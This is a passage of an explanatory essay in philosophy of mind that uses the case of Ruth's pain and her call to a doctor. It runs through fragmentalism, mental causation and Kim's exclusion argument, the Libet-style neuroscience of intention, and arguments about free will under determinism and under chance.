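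The main problem for fragmentalism is logical. People normally assume that if P is a fact and Q is a fact, then "P and Q" is true. Fragmentalists have to reject this inference when P and Q belong to different fragments, or they will end up asserting contradictions. They also have to explain what makes some facts belong together. They cannot simply define a fragment as a largest possible collection of compatible facts. Suppose Ruth's only fact were "I am in pain", while the doctor's facts were "I am in pain" and "I am hungry". The definition would then count only the doctor's collection as a fragment, because Ruth's is part of it. Fragmentalists could add negative facts, such as "I am not hungry", or treat belonging together as basic. DeBrota and List add that fragmentalists would need to revise many of the tools that philosophers and scientists use, including possible worlds and probability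 theory.

#### Many subjective worlds

List tentatively prefers to give up the idea that there is one world. He proposes that each conscious subject has their own centred world. Ruth's world is ⟨w, r⟩ and the doctor's is ⟨w, d⟩. The two worlds share all the impersonal facts, including the facts about her appendix and his kitchen, but "I see a dark room" is a fact only in hers. All these worlds are equally real, but only one is present to each subject. List models this on Lewis's view that all possible worlds are real, but each is actual only for the people who live in it.

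A perspective in List's sense has to specify everything the subject experiences, not just the subject's location. List thinks this helps explain why Ruth's pain and her worry belong to one mind, and why she cannot feel the doctor's experiences. Her pain and worry hold in the same centred world, while the doctor's experiences hold in a different one. These answers follow from the theory, but they do not explain much, since List introduced centred worlds to separate one person's experiences from another's.

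The theory reverses the usual relation between the physical and the mental. Each centred world fixes an impersonal world, but not the other way round. DeBrota and List suggest that the objective world is an abstraction that people reach by keeping only what stays the same across subjective worlds. This makes it hard to say what a universe without conscious beings would be, because there would be no subjective worlds to abstract it from.

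List also needs laws that specify which perspectives can go with which physical conditions. Different neuroscientific theories could supply these laws. Supporters of integrated information theory might say, for example, that a perspective exists wherever information is most highly integrated. But List would still have to accept the laws as basic, as Chalmers does with his. He has therefore added many worlds without explaining why a brain gives rise to any perspective at all.

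### A parallel in quantum mechanics

DeBrota and List think that these departures from objectivism would look less extravagant if physics required one too. In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed that the predictions of quantum mechanics conflict with a combination of three assumptions. Roughly, these are that distant measurements do not affect each other, that experimenters' choices of what to measure do not depend on one another or on the particles, and that the results are objective facts. Some physicists respond by giving up the third assumption. In Carlo Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, a result is a fact only relative to a system that takes part in the interaction. QBists treat quantum theory as a tool that each person uses from his or her own standpoint, and some speak of a separate world for each user. Other physicists keep objective results by accepting influences at a distance.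 DeBrota and List do not claim that consciousness explains quantum mechanics or the reverse. Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, gives a further reason to doubt that relational physics helps. The laws that relate one perspective to another are themselves stated from no perspective. Someone could know all these laws, and every result relative to every system, without finding "I am Ruth" among them. The parallel with physics gives some support to the idea that facts can be relative, but DeBrota and List think that relative facts are not genuinely first-personal.

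### Why am I this person?

The philosopher Benj Hellie refers to himself as "the Hellie-subject" and asks, "why is it me?" He calls this a "vertiginous question". A dualist can tell him that the Hellie-subject has a pain in its right arm and the Chalmers-subject has one in its left, but this does not seem to explain why the right-arm pain is the one he feels. Hellie concludes that a satisfactory theory must be "inegalitarian", treating one subject's experiences differently from everyone else's.

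If Ruth asks why she feels Ruth's pain, someone who denies that there are first-personal facts can answer that she is Ruth and her nerves are connected to her own appendix. On this view, the answer seems incomplete because she imagines an "I" that could have been given her neighbour's life instead. If there is no such "I", there is nothing more to explain.

List grants that the fact that he is having these experiences may have no explanation, but he insists that a theory should at least include it as a brute fact, which impersonal theories cannot do. The alternatives to solipsism also have trouble meeting this demand. A fragmentalist says that "I am Ruth" and "I am the doctor" are both facts, and Merlo worries that this undermines the sense in which any one subject is special. List says that "I am Ruth" is a fact in Ruth's world and "I am the doctor" is a fact in the doctor's. Someone who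 knew this about every world would know who each subject was, but not which of them she was. DeBrota and List make the same complaint about relative facts. List can answer that the fact holds absolutely in Ruth's world, but it is hard to see how this differs from its being true from Ruth's standpoint, which a defender of the impersonal picture also accepts. Hare does give one subject a special place without qualification, but only by denying that anyone else's pain is present. If Hellie's question leads to that denial, that is a good reason to suspect that something is wrong with the question.

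## Whether mental states cause actions

Ruth would say she picked up the phone because her side hurt and she had decided to call. If her pain made no difference to what she did, people are badly wrong about what pain is for, and if her decision made no difference, it is hard to see how the call was up to her. Philosophers once asked how an immaterial soul could move a body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains that they now mostly ask how mental properties could be relevant to what bodies do.

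### Kim's exclusion argument

The Korean-American philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that four plausible claims cannot all be true:

1. Mental causation: mental states cause some physical events, such as the movement of Ruth's hand.
2. Causal closure: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. No systematic overdetermination: the physical effects of mental states do not regularly have two separate causes, each of which would have been enough.
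4. Distinctness: mental causes are distinct from physical causes.

Suppose Ruth's pain caused her hand to move. By premise 2, something physical, such as activity in her nerves, was also enough to move it. By premise 4, the pain and the nerve activity are two causes. An event can have two sufficient causes, as when two bullets reach a man's heart at the same instant, but that is a rare coincidence. Every deliberate movement would involve such a coincidence, which premise 3 rules out.

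Identity theorists reject premise 4. If pain is a brain state, the movement of Ruth's hand had one cause that people can describe in two ways. Interactionists reject premise 2, so they must hold that physical causes do not fully explain some movements in the brain. Epiphenomenalists reject premise 1 and accept that her pain had no effects.

Kim aimed the argument mainly at non-reductive physicalists, who want to keep the first two premises without identifying mental properties with physical ones. According to *What’s Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023), he concluded that they should give up their position, since there are mental causes. Kim thought that beliefs and intentions could still have effects because functional definitions would reduce them to brain states, much as biologists reduced genes to DNA. He came to think that the felt quality of pain could not be reduced this way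 and accepted that it probably has no effects.

Many non-reductive physicalists answer that the comparison with two bullets is misleading. Each bullet could have arrived without the other, whereas a physicalist thinks that the brain state guarantees the pain, so it is no coincidence that both are present. They also object that Kim's reasoning would imply that hurricanes don't flatten houses, because the moving air molecules are already enough to do it. Kim's defenders can say that a hurricane is just air moving in a certain way, so there is no second cause to exclude. But this reply reduces hurricanes to moving air, and non-reductive physicalists deny that pain can be reduced in the same way. Dualists cannot use the point about the bullets so easily, since they think the brain state could have occurred without the pain.

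### Epiphenomenalism and what people say about their pain

The Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work without helping to turn the wheels. On this view, Ruth's pain would be a by-product of her brain and would not cause her actions.

If so, the pain plays no part even in her telling the doctor that it hurts. Her zombie duplicate, who feels nothing, says the same thing, and she would have said it too if she had felt nothing. Likewise, if an epiphenomenalist writes a book about experience, the experiences described in it would have had no influence on what the author wrote. This is a worse problem than the debunking argument poses for other realists, because they can look for some way that experience contributes to what people say about it, and the epiphenomenalist has already ruled that out.

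The best reply is that two things can reliably occur together without either causing the other. Low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm, so sailors can trust the barometer. In the same way, one brain state might cause both Ruth's pain and her statement that she is in pain. But sailors trust barometers because they have seen storms arrive after the needle fell. Nobody can check reports of pain against pain itself in this way, because the person checking would announce the same result whether or not there was any pain.

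William James raised a different objection. Burns hurt, and food tastes good to a hungry animal. Natural selection can explain this if feelings influence behaviour, since animals that enjoyed being burned would not have lived long. But if feelings do nothing, such animals would have survived just as well, as long as they still pulled away from the fire. Epiphenomenalists must then treat the match between feelings and their usual causes as a convenient feature of the laws that link brains with experience. This is consistent, but it is a lot to accept in order to keep the other three premises.

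### The pigeon that pecks at red

Some philosophers think that Kim's argument depends on a mistaken idea of causation. According to interventionists such as James Woodward and Judea Pearl, a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect when other relevant factors stay the same. Pushing a barometer's needle down will not bring on a storm, so the needle's position does not cause storms.

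In a 1992 essay, Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. It pecks when someone shows it a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, because anything scarlet is red. But the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, and it would have ignored a blue one. Yablo concluded that the triangle's redness is a better candidate for the cause than its exact shade, which includes detail that made no difference.

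List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, apply this idea to the mind. On the account of causation they defend, a state makes a difference to an effect if two conditions hold:

1. If the state were present, the effect would occur.
2. If the state were absent, the effect would not occur.

An exact pattern of nerve activity, N, realized Ruth's intention to call the doctor. N meets the first condition but fails the second. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later, N would have been absent, but Ruth would still have intended to call and would still have picked up the phone. Her intention meets both conditions, because without it she would have stayed where she was. So her intention, rather than N, made the difference. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, calls this feature of mental causes "realization-insensitivity", meaning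 that the effect would have followed even if the physical details had been slightly different.

The result depends on the facts of each case. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at scarlet, the shade would have made the difference, not redness in general. Similarly, if the slightest change in N would have kept Ruth's hand still, her intention would not have been the cause. List and Menzies therefore treat Kim's principle of exclusion as a contingent claim that holds in some cases and fails in others. They can agree that N was sufficient for the movement, as causal closure requires, but they deny that a sufficient physical state always prevents a mental state from being a cause.

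An opponent may object that the other factors have not been held fixed. To test whether Ruth's intention matters, one should presumably change it while leaving her neurons alone. But if physicalism is true, nobody can do this, just as nobody can remove a triangle's redness and leave it scarlet. Redness would fail this test even in the pigeon's case, so the test is surely too strict.

Kim answered that making a difference is not enough. He thought that a cause has to produce its effect, as one billiard ball moves another by striking it, and that agents act only if they produce their movements in this sense. In the pigeon's case, light of a particular wavelength left the triangle and struck the bird's retina, and it is hard to see what redness in general could add to that process. On this view, List and Menzies have described a true pattern in Ruth's behaviour, but her neurons alone produce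 that behaviour.

This answer also has a problem, because if only production counts as causation, many of the causes that scientists cite are not causes. Doctors say, for example, that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, but a missing vitamin does not physically act on anything. The interventionist notion also seems more useful for questions about control. Anyone who wanted to stop Ruth from calling would have to change her mind, since replacing N with another realizer of the same intention would not stop her.

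The interventionist reply helps less with the felt quality of pain. A physicalist can say that without the pain, Ruth's brain would have been in a different state and she might not have called. A dualist can say the same if the laws linking brains with experience stay in force. But the dualist also believes that the same brain state could have occurred without the pain under different laws, and then Ruth would have called anyway. List and Stoljar (2017), in *Does the exclusion argument put any pressure on dualism?*, still think dualists have a plausible response. In one sense of "distinct", dualists can deny that a physical cause excludes a distinct mental cause, and in another sense the exclusion argument is not persuasive. Someone who shares Kim's view of causation will probably not be convinced, since the neurons would have moved Ruth's hand with or without the feeling.

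### Libet's clock

Some scientists think experiments have shown that conscious intentions arrive too late to cause anything. The most famous experiment is by the American physiologist Benjamin Libet. *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) compared the time when the brain begins to prepare a movement with the time when the person becomes aware of wanting to move.

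Libet's study used data from five students. Each sat in a lounge chair and watched a spot of light move around a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. After the first full turn, the students could flex the fingers or wrist of their right hand at any moment. To discourage planning, Libet told them to "let the urge to act appear on its own". After each movement, the students reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

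Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that precedes movements people make at their own pace. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had described it in 1965. The change is too small to see clearly in a single recording, so a computer averaged 40 recordings, lined up at the moment the forearm muscle became active.

When the students reported no planning, the readiness potential began on average about 350 milliseconds before the reported wish to move, and at least 150 milliseconds before it. When they had planned some of the movements, the average gap was about 800 milliseconds. *Do We Have Free Will?* (Libet, 1999) gives a simpler timetable for a spontaneous movement. The potential starts 550 milliseconds before the act, and awareness comes 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain starts such acts unconsciously, but he did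 not think this abolished free will, because a person still has time to veto the movement.

Later work gives some support to the veto. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a computer to detect the readiness potential and flash a stop signal when it appeared. People could still cancel the movement until about 200 milliseconds before it was due. List argues that if people can abort an action after the potential has begun, the potential is not the cause that makes the difference to whether they act. He sees it as part of the physical machinery that carries out a voluntary action. A critic of free will can reply that the veto needs a cause too, and that Libet did not show that the veto begins consciously.

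#### Whether the clock gives the right time

Libet knew that people might misreport times measured in fractions of a second, so in some trials he gave the students a faint pulse on the hand and asked when they had felt it. Each student had a characteristic error, which Libet could take into account. Unlike a pulse, however, a wish to move may not have a definite beginning.

Other experiments suggest that people partly work out when they decided from what happens afterwards. William Banks and Eve Isham (2009) played a beep just after people pressed a button, and found that people reported deciding later when the beep came later, even though the beep could not have affected the brain activity before the movement. More recent results are mixed. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, altered people's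 bodily sensations without changing the results. *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness* (2026) describes effects of attention on both the preparation of voluntary actions and people's awareness of them.

The students had also knowingly agreed, long before any of this, to sit in the chair and move a hand from time to time. *The performance of mind* (2026) argues that their conscious intention to move therefore preceded the readiness potential, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late.

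### Predicting a choice from a scan

Libet's students chose when to move but not which movement to make. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues gave people a choice between two buttons, one for each hand, while a functional MRI scanner recorded their brain activity. A new letter appeared on a screen every half second. The participants pressed either button when they felt the urge, after about 22 seconds on average, then indicated which letter had been showing when they decided. In 88.6 per cent of cases, they placed the decision within the last second before the movement.

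Soon and colleagues trained a program to predict from patterns of brain activity which button a person would press. In two regions, one at the very front of the brain and one in the parietal cortex further back, the patterns carried some information about the choice seven seconds before the decision. The scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind nerve activity, so they estimated the true lead at up to ten seconds. An error of a few hundred milliseconds in reading a clock could not explain a gap that long.

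The early predictions were right only 50 to 60 per cent of the time, though, and guessing would be right half the time. In a 2013 follow-up, Soon's team asked people to choose between adding and subtracting numbers. Why Evolution Is True's *Yet another experiment showing that conscious “decisions” are made unconsciously* (2013), a biologist's blog post, reports that the choice could be predicted four seconds ahead with about 60 per cent accuracy, and argues that such results are becoming harder to dismiss. But someone can call 60 coin tosses out of 100 by knowing that the coin is biased, without knowing how the next toss will land. Likewise, an early bias towards the left button is compatible with a decision that the person makes later.

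The bias may only reflect the patterns people tend to fall into when they try to choose at random. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed in 2012 that a program given only a person's previous choices could predict the next one about as well as a program given brain data. Soon and colleagues say they made sure that no information carried over from one trial to the next. They also warned, in a press release published by idw, a German science news service, that "we do not know yet where the final decision is made".

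### Accumulating noise

Libet assumed that the start of the readiness potential was the start of a process leading to the movement. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene suggested that it might have no real start. In their model, activity *x* in the motor system changes in small steps of time Δ*t*:

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a weak, steady push that comes from the person having agreed to move at some point, and *k* is a leak that keeps the activity from building up indefinitely. The last term is noise, in which *ξ* is a new random number at each step and *c* sets the size of the noise. The push brings *x* near a threshold but not over it. Eventually a random fluctuation carries *x* over the threshold, and the person moves.

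Libet selected his recordings by lining them up at the movement, so he could not see how often activity drifted upwards and then sank back without any movement. An analyst would make the same kind of selection if she took every occasion on which a share price first reached £100 and averaged the weeks before each one. She would see a steady climb even if the prices moved at random, because she had selected the occasions on which they happened to rise.

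If this is right, the nearest thing to a decision is the crossing of the threshold, and the slow rise is not a decision that the brain made half a second early. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* reports that on this model the crossing comes about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they decided. The gap that Libet found between decision and awareness then nearly disappears.

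Schurger and his colleagues tested the model by sometimes playing a click while people waited to move and asking them to respond to it immediately. The model predicts that responses will be fastest when activity is already near the threshold, and the recordings before the fastest responses did show a slow drift like a readiness potential. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, later made the model's noise more realistic by making each fluctuation depend on those just before it, as in a real brain.

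Noise may not fully explain the brain activity that precedes self-chosen actions. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) asked people to wait for a visual target. In some trials people could skip the wait whenever they liked, and in others they were told when to skip. Brain activity became more similar across trials before the self-chosen skips, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. The accumulator model could reproduce this only if the noise decreased before the movement.

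### Choices that matter

In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues reported an experiment testing whether decisions with consequences involve the same brain activity as arbitrary ones, such as when to flex a wrist. They showed people pairs of charities and asked them to choose one by pressing a key. In some rounds, the choice could send $1,000 to the chosen charity and nothing to the other. In other rounds, each charity would get $500 whichever key the person pressed.

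The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before the ones that mattered. The movement was the same in both cases, so the potential does not seem to be a general sign of a decision. It may appear mainly when people have no reason to prefer one option and let a fluctuation determine their choice. Giving to charity is still very different from choosing a career, but the result makes it unsafe to draw conclusions about Ruth's call from studies of wrist movements.

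Even the timing is supported by less evidence than its fame suggests. In a 2021 meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments, Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese found an overall pattern of times that resembled Libet's. But only six studies had measured the gap between the brain activity and the conscious intention, and the combined estimate was very uncertain.

### Recent work and a proposal to measure free will

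Researchers have largely moved from asking how early the readiness potential begins to asking what it is. *Probing for intentions* (2025) concludes that the early part of the potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) points out that most experiments have studied only one of the several features that can make an action voluntary, which include being conscious of the action, having no immediate outside trigger and acting for a reason.

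In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, Verschure (2026) proposes replacing the question "Is the will free?" with six abilities that researchers could measure. He thinks an agent needs all six and that each comes in degrees.

| Capacity | What the agent can do | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | think about things that are not in front of it | it merely reacts to stimuli |
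| Endogenous drive | act from needs of its own | it has no goals of its own |
| Leeway | come up with several courses of action | only one option ever occurs to it |
| Normative self-governance | hold back impulses that conflict with norms | it acts on its desires without evaluating them |
| Diachronic integrity | stick to plans and promises | any distraction can end a plan |
| Experiential ownership | tell its own doings from other events | it cannot tell what it did from what happened to it |

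The companion paper, *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, gives a measure for each capacity. The measure of leeway rises with the range of workable alternatives an agent comes up with. It falls to zero if there is only one, or if the agent's activity loses all structure, so a person who behaved at random would not score highly. Verschure wants to test the scheme by disabling or disturbing the capacities one at a time in living and artificial systems.

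He also explains Libet's delay. Automatic processes can handle an action as simple as flexing a wrist, and conscious thought mainly works by judging past actions and shaping later ones. Ruth's embarrassment after the last false alarm could not change that call, but it kept her awake for ten minutes before this one. If consciousness works on this timescale, it does not matter that awareness lags behind a twitch.

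These measures would capture much more of what Ruth was doing than a readiness potential does, but they would not settle whether a high score amounts to free will. Verschure criticises Dennett for changing the subject from authorship to the absence of coercion. But Verschure holds that an agent comes up with its alternatives deterministically, from its own history, so philosophers who think free will requires indeterminism can accuse him of changing the subject too.

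### What experiments can settle

Suppose experimenters found that a scan taken when Ruth woke up could predict almost perfectly whether she would call, whatever she went on to think about during the next ten minutes. This would be much more worrying than a readiness potential, because her deliberation would seem to have no effect on the outcome. No experiment described here comes close to showing this. Brain activity before a decision should not alone surprise a physicalist, who expects decisions to have causes in the brain like anything else a person does. *Free Will and Neuroscience* similarly objects that laboratories do not measure the free will people have in mind when they ask whether a violent offender could have done otherwise.

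A better test of whether intentions matter is to give people different intentions and see what they do. Sheina Orbell and colleagues did this in 1997 with women who meant to examine their breasts for lumps during the coming month. They asked some of the women to write down when and where they would do it, and all of these later reported doing so, compared with 53 per cent of those who had not made a specific plan. By the interventionist standard, this is good evidence that forming an intention makes a difference to action.

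An epiphenomenalist can accept the result and say that writing the plan changed the women's brains, and that this change caused their actions. An identity theorist will say that the change in their brains was the new intention. No experimenter can give someone a new intention and leave her brain exactly as it was, so both will expect the same results from every study of this kind.

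## Free will under determinism and under chance

Suppose Ruth's decision to call the doctor did move her hand. The decision may still not have been up to her if the distant past had already fixed it or if it was a matter of luck. How serious these worries are depends partly on what people mean by free will.

In one sense, free will requires alternative possibilities, which means that two or more actions are open to a person when she chooses. Peter van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, pictures time as a road that forks. Jane, who is deciding whether to confess or keep deceiving someone, has free will on this occasion if she is able to take either fork. Other philosophers care more about where an action comes from. Robert Kane describes free will as the power of agents to be "the ultimate creators or originators" of their own purposes. Still others use the term for whatever control a person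 needs to be morally responsible. Moral responsibility seems to require more than alternatives, since a dog may be able to run either way round a tree, but nobody would hold it morally responsible for going the wrong way.

In *Ginet's Principle*, van Inwagen (2025) complains that philosophers ruined "free will" as a useful technical term by adding requirements to it. He would reserve it for the ability to perform either of two incompatible actions when deciding between them. His best-known argument is meant to show that nobody has this ability if determinism is true.

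### The consequence argument

If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the state of the world long before Ruth's birth together entail that she calls the doctor. She has no choice about the laws or the distant past. Van Inwagen concluded in 1983 that she has no choice about what follows from them either, including her call.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) sets out his formal version. Let □*p* mean that *p* is logically necessary, and let N*p* mean that *p* is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true. Van Inwagen uses two rules:

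- Alpha: from □*p*, infer N*p*.
- Beta: from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*.

Alpha is hard to doubt, because nobody has a choice about logical truths. Beta also looks plausible. If the sun is about to explode, and nobody has a choice about that or about whether an explosion would end all life on Earth, then nobody seems to have a choice about whether life on Earth will end.

Let *H* describe the complete state of the world at some time before people existed, let *L* state all the laws of nature, and let *P* be "Ruth calls the doctor".

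1. □((*H* & *L*) → *P*), if determinism is true.
2. □(*H* → (*L* → *P*)), from 1 by ordinary logic.
3. N(*H* → (*L* → *P*)), from 2 by Alpha.
4. N*H*, because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(*L* → *P*), from 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. N*L*, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. N*P*, from 5 and 6 by Beta.

Any other truth could take the place of *P*, so if determinism is true, nobody ever has a choice about anything. The argument doesn't depend on any claim about brains or matter, so it would still apply to Ruth if she had an immaterial soul that obeyed deterministic laws.

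Fatalists mistakenly infer that tomorrow's rain is necessary from the necessary truth that if it is going to rain tomorrow, it will. Van Inwagen avoids this mistake by concluding only that nobody has a choice about Ruth's call, not that the call is necessary, and he needs Beta to reach that conclusion.

### A coin that nobody tosses

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta is invalid. They first proved that Alpha and Beta together imply a principle called agglomeration, which lets us infer N(*p* & *q*) from N*p* and N*q*. The proof starts from a logical truth, *p* → (*q* → (*p* & *q*)). By Alpha, nobody has a choice about it. Applying Beta with N*p* gives N(*q* → (*p* & *q*)), and applying it again with N*q* gives N(*p* & *q*).

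They then found a case in which agglomeration fails. Sally could toss a fair coin, but she leaves it in her pocket. The coin does not land heads, and nobody has a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. For the same reason, nobody has a choice about its not landing tails. But Sally does have a choice about whether it lands neither heads nor tails, since she could have tossed it. Alpha is beyond serious doubt, so Beta must be invalid, as van Inwagen conceded in 2000.

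The argument can survive with a different rule. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield proposed inferring N*q* from N*p* and □(*p* → *q*). Their argument starts from the single premise that nobody has a choice about the past and the laws taken together. The coin is not a counterexample to their rule. But without agglomeration they cannot derive this premise from the separate premises that nobody has a choice about the past and that nobody has a choice about the laws, so they need some other reason to accept it.

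Van Inwagen kept Beta and changed the meaning of N. He now calls a truth "untouchable" if nobody has ever been able to act in a way that it *might* have been false. Sally could have tossed the coin, and then it might have landed heads. So the truth that the coin does not land heads is not untouchable, and the case is no longer a counterexample to Beta.

Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, proves that Beta is valid on this reading. A truth is untouchable if it would still have been true whatever anyone had done, among the things people are able to do. Suppose that *p* and "if *p* then *q*" are both untouchable. If someone performed any action she is able to perform, both would still be true, and so would *q*, because it follows from them logically. The proof uses only standard rules for quantifiers and for reasoning about what would have happened. Hausmann leaves open whether the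 laws and the past really are untouchable.

Other recent work shows how much depends on the reading of "no choice about". On a common alternative reading, a person can make something false only if she can do something such that, if she did it, the thing *would* be false. Waldrop (2022), in *A Problem for Counterfactual Sufficiency*, argues that this reading conflicts with Lewis's widely accepted logic of counterfactuals. In that logic, if Sally tosses the coin and it lands heads, then "If Sally tossed the coin, it would land heads" is true. Sally would therefore count as able to make it land heads, although tossing a coin gives nobody that control. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) uses Robert Stalnaker's theory to defend the original rule. On that theory, an untossed coin either would have landed heads or would have landed tails. If it would have landed heads,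 Sally was able to do something that would have led to heads, and the example no longer works.

Van Inwagen's new definition also has odd results. Hausmann points out that a barber who is shaving himself counts as able to falsify every false statement, including "2 + 2 = 5". This doesn't harm the argument, because *H* and *L* are true. But the more technical the definition becomes, the less anyone can rely on the everyday conviction that the past and the laws are not up to us. To resist the argument, a compatibilist now has to reject one of those premises, and David Lewis had already explained how.

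### Lewis on breaking the laws

In a 1981 essay, Lewis imagined that determinism was true and that he had kept his hand down during a vote at a department meeting. The past and the laws of nature together entailed that his hand would stay down. So if he had raised it, either the past or the laws would have been different. His opponent says that he could have raised his hand only if he had an incredible power to change one of them.

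Lewis thought that if he had raised his hand, the past would have been the same until shortly before his decision. Then a tiny event that the actual laws rule out, perhaps in his brain, would have led him to decide differently. So he accepted that he was able to raise his hand, and that a law would not have held if he had. But he denied that he was able to break a law. The tiny event would have come before his hand went up, so raising his hand would neither have been that event nor have caused it. A man who could run faster than light would be able to break a law, because his running would itself break one.

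Someone who thinks that the laws of nature hold in every case worth considering can make the same distinction about the past. She will say that if Lewis had raised his hand, history would have been slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang. But it does not follow that he could have *caused* the Big Bang to be different.

This is a good reply to the charge that compatibilists believe in superhuman powers. Still, many people find even the weaker ability hard to believe in, because they assume that a person can do only what fits the actual past and laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Lewis defeats the attempt to show that compatibilism is absurd, but that incompatibilists still have a natural way to understand the limits on what people can do.

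Van Inwagen defends that natural understanding with Carl Ginet's remark that "our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past." Suppose the past and the laws of nature already settle that Tim will have three martinis at tonight's reception. A compatibilist who believes in determinism may tell him the next day that he was able to stop at two. Van Inwagen says she is crediting Tim with the ability to do something he will do only if something causally impossible happens first.

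Van Inwagen illustrates the oddity with a promise. You somehow know that you will answer "Yes" to an important question next week, and a friend begs you to promise to say "No". You want to reply that you would not be able to keep the promise, but as a compatibilist you think that you *are* able to say "No". Van Inwagen is not sure what the compatibilist should say instead. It seems the compatibilist can reply that an honest promise requires an expectation of keeping it, and that people sometimes refuse to promise things they are able to do. For example, a smoker who is able to quit might refuse to promise to because she doesn't expect that she will.

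Van Inwagen describes his work as "counting costs" and does not claim to have refuted compatibilism. He advises compatibilists to accept that determined agents have these strange abilities and to point out that nobody ever exercises them. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee denies that free action in a deterministic world requires the ability to perform miracles. But she thinks Lewis's view of laws cannot rule out that people have this ability, and that he needed a better account of ability. Lewis had begun to write one before his death. In *Nihil Obstat*, Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle explain that on this account a person is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle, meaning something that robustly prevents her from doing it.

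*No Easy Compatibilism* concludes that denying that the past or the laws of nature are fixed always has a theoretical drawback, and that newer strategies, such as placing choice at a higher level of description than physics, do not avoid the problem. A naturalist who believes in determinism can accept this drawback and still hold that people could have chosen otherwise, but she cannot also hold that a free choice adds to one fixed past under one fixed set of laws.

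### What physics leaves open

A naturalist need not accept determinism, since the laws that govern human behaviour could be laws about chances.

Quantum mechanics leaves open whether the world is deterministic, as Allori and Bricmont (2025) explain in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*. In the textbook version, the wave function collapses at random when someone makes a measurement. In the version that Louis de Broglie proposed in the 1920s and David Bohm revived in 1952, there is no collapse. Particles always have definite positions, and the wave function guides them along definite paths. Probabilities are needed only because nobody can find out exactly where the particles are. Both versions make the same predictions, so no laboratory result so far favours one over the other.

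The noise in the brain that Schurger used to explain Libet's results does not show whether the brain is deterministic either. A process can be too complicated to predict and still be deterministic, as the weather would be in Newton's physics.

### The replayed decision

Suppose the textbook version is right, and at ten past three nothing had yet settled whether Ruth would call. Van Inwagen, who believes in free will and thinks it requires indeterminism, argued in 2000 that indeterminism also creates a problem for free will. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes the thought experiment, in which God returns the universe to exactly its state before a decision a thousand times, and observers watch what happens each time.

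Ruth has the same pain, the same memory of the false alarm and the same thoughts up to the last moment in every replay. Sometimes she calls and sometimes she waits. Over many replays, the proportion of calls settles, perhaps at 30 per cent. Before the next replay, an observer can say only that there is a 30 per cent chance that she will call. Since nothing about Ruth differs between the replays in which she calls and those in which she waits, the result appears to be a matter of luck, including on the real night, which was just another run of the same process.

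Pruss (2022) distinguishes three possible results: the proportion of calls might settle at a figure between 0 and 1, Ruth might do the same thing every time, or the proportion might keep drifting. If she did the same thing every time, the observers would suspect that something had fixed her choice. A drifting proportion would make her choice harder to predict but would not give her more control. If no pattern of results would look like control, perhaps counting Ruth's choices cannot show whether she has it.

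The word "luck" is also ambiguous. Van Woudenberg (2020), in *On Freedom's Mystery*, distinguishes four things people may mean when they attribute something to chance: that it is unpredictable, that it has no determining cause, that no agent controls it, or that no agent intended it. He argues that van Inwagen's argument fails on all four readings. In this story, Ruth's call had no determining cause, but she intended it and had a reason for it. Assuming that an act without a determining cause is outside the agent's control would beg the question.

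In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo argues that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish an undetermined action from a plainly random outcome that nobody would count as an exercise of free will. Suppose engineers fitted Ruth's brain with a device that waits until she is torn between two options and then picks one at random. She would still act for a reason whichever option it picked, but the device would have settled the choice. A libertarian has to explain how Ruth settles it herself in the ordinary case.

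Van Inwagen finds both the consequence argument and the argument from chance so plausible that free will remains a mystery to him, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Thinking about Free Will*. Other libertarians have tried to identify the missing difference.

### Kane's undetermined efforts

Kane imagines a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to get to the meeting. He suggests that she makes two efforts at once, one toward each goal, and that the conflict stirs up activity in her brain that magnifies tiny quantum uncertainties. Her reasons cause her choice but make it only probable. Whichever effort succeeds, she has done something she was trying to do and had reasons to do.

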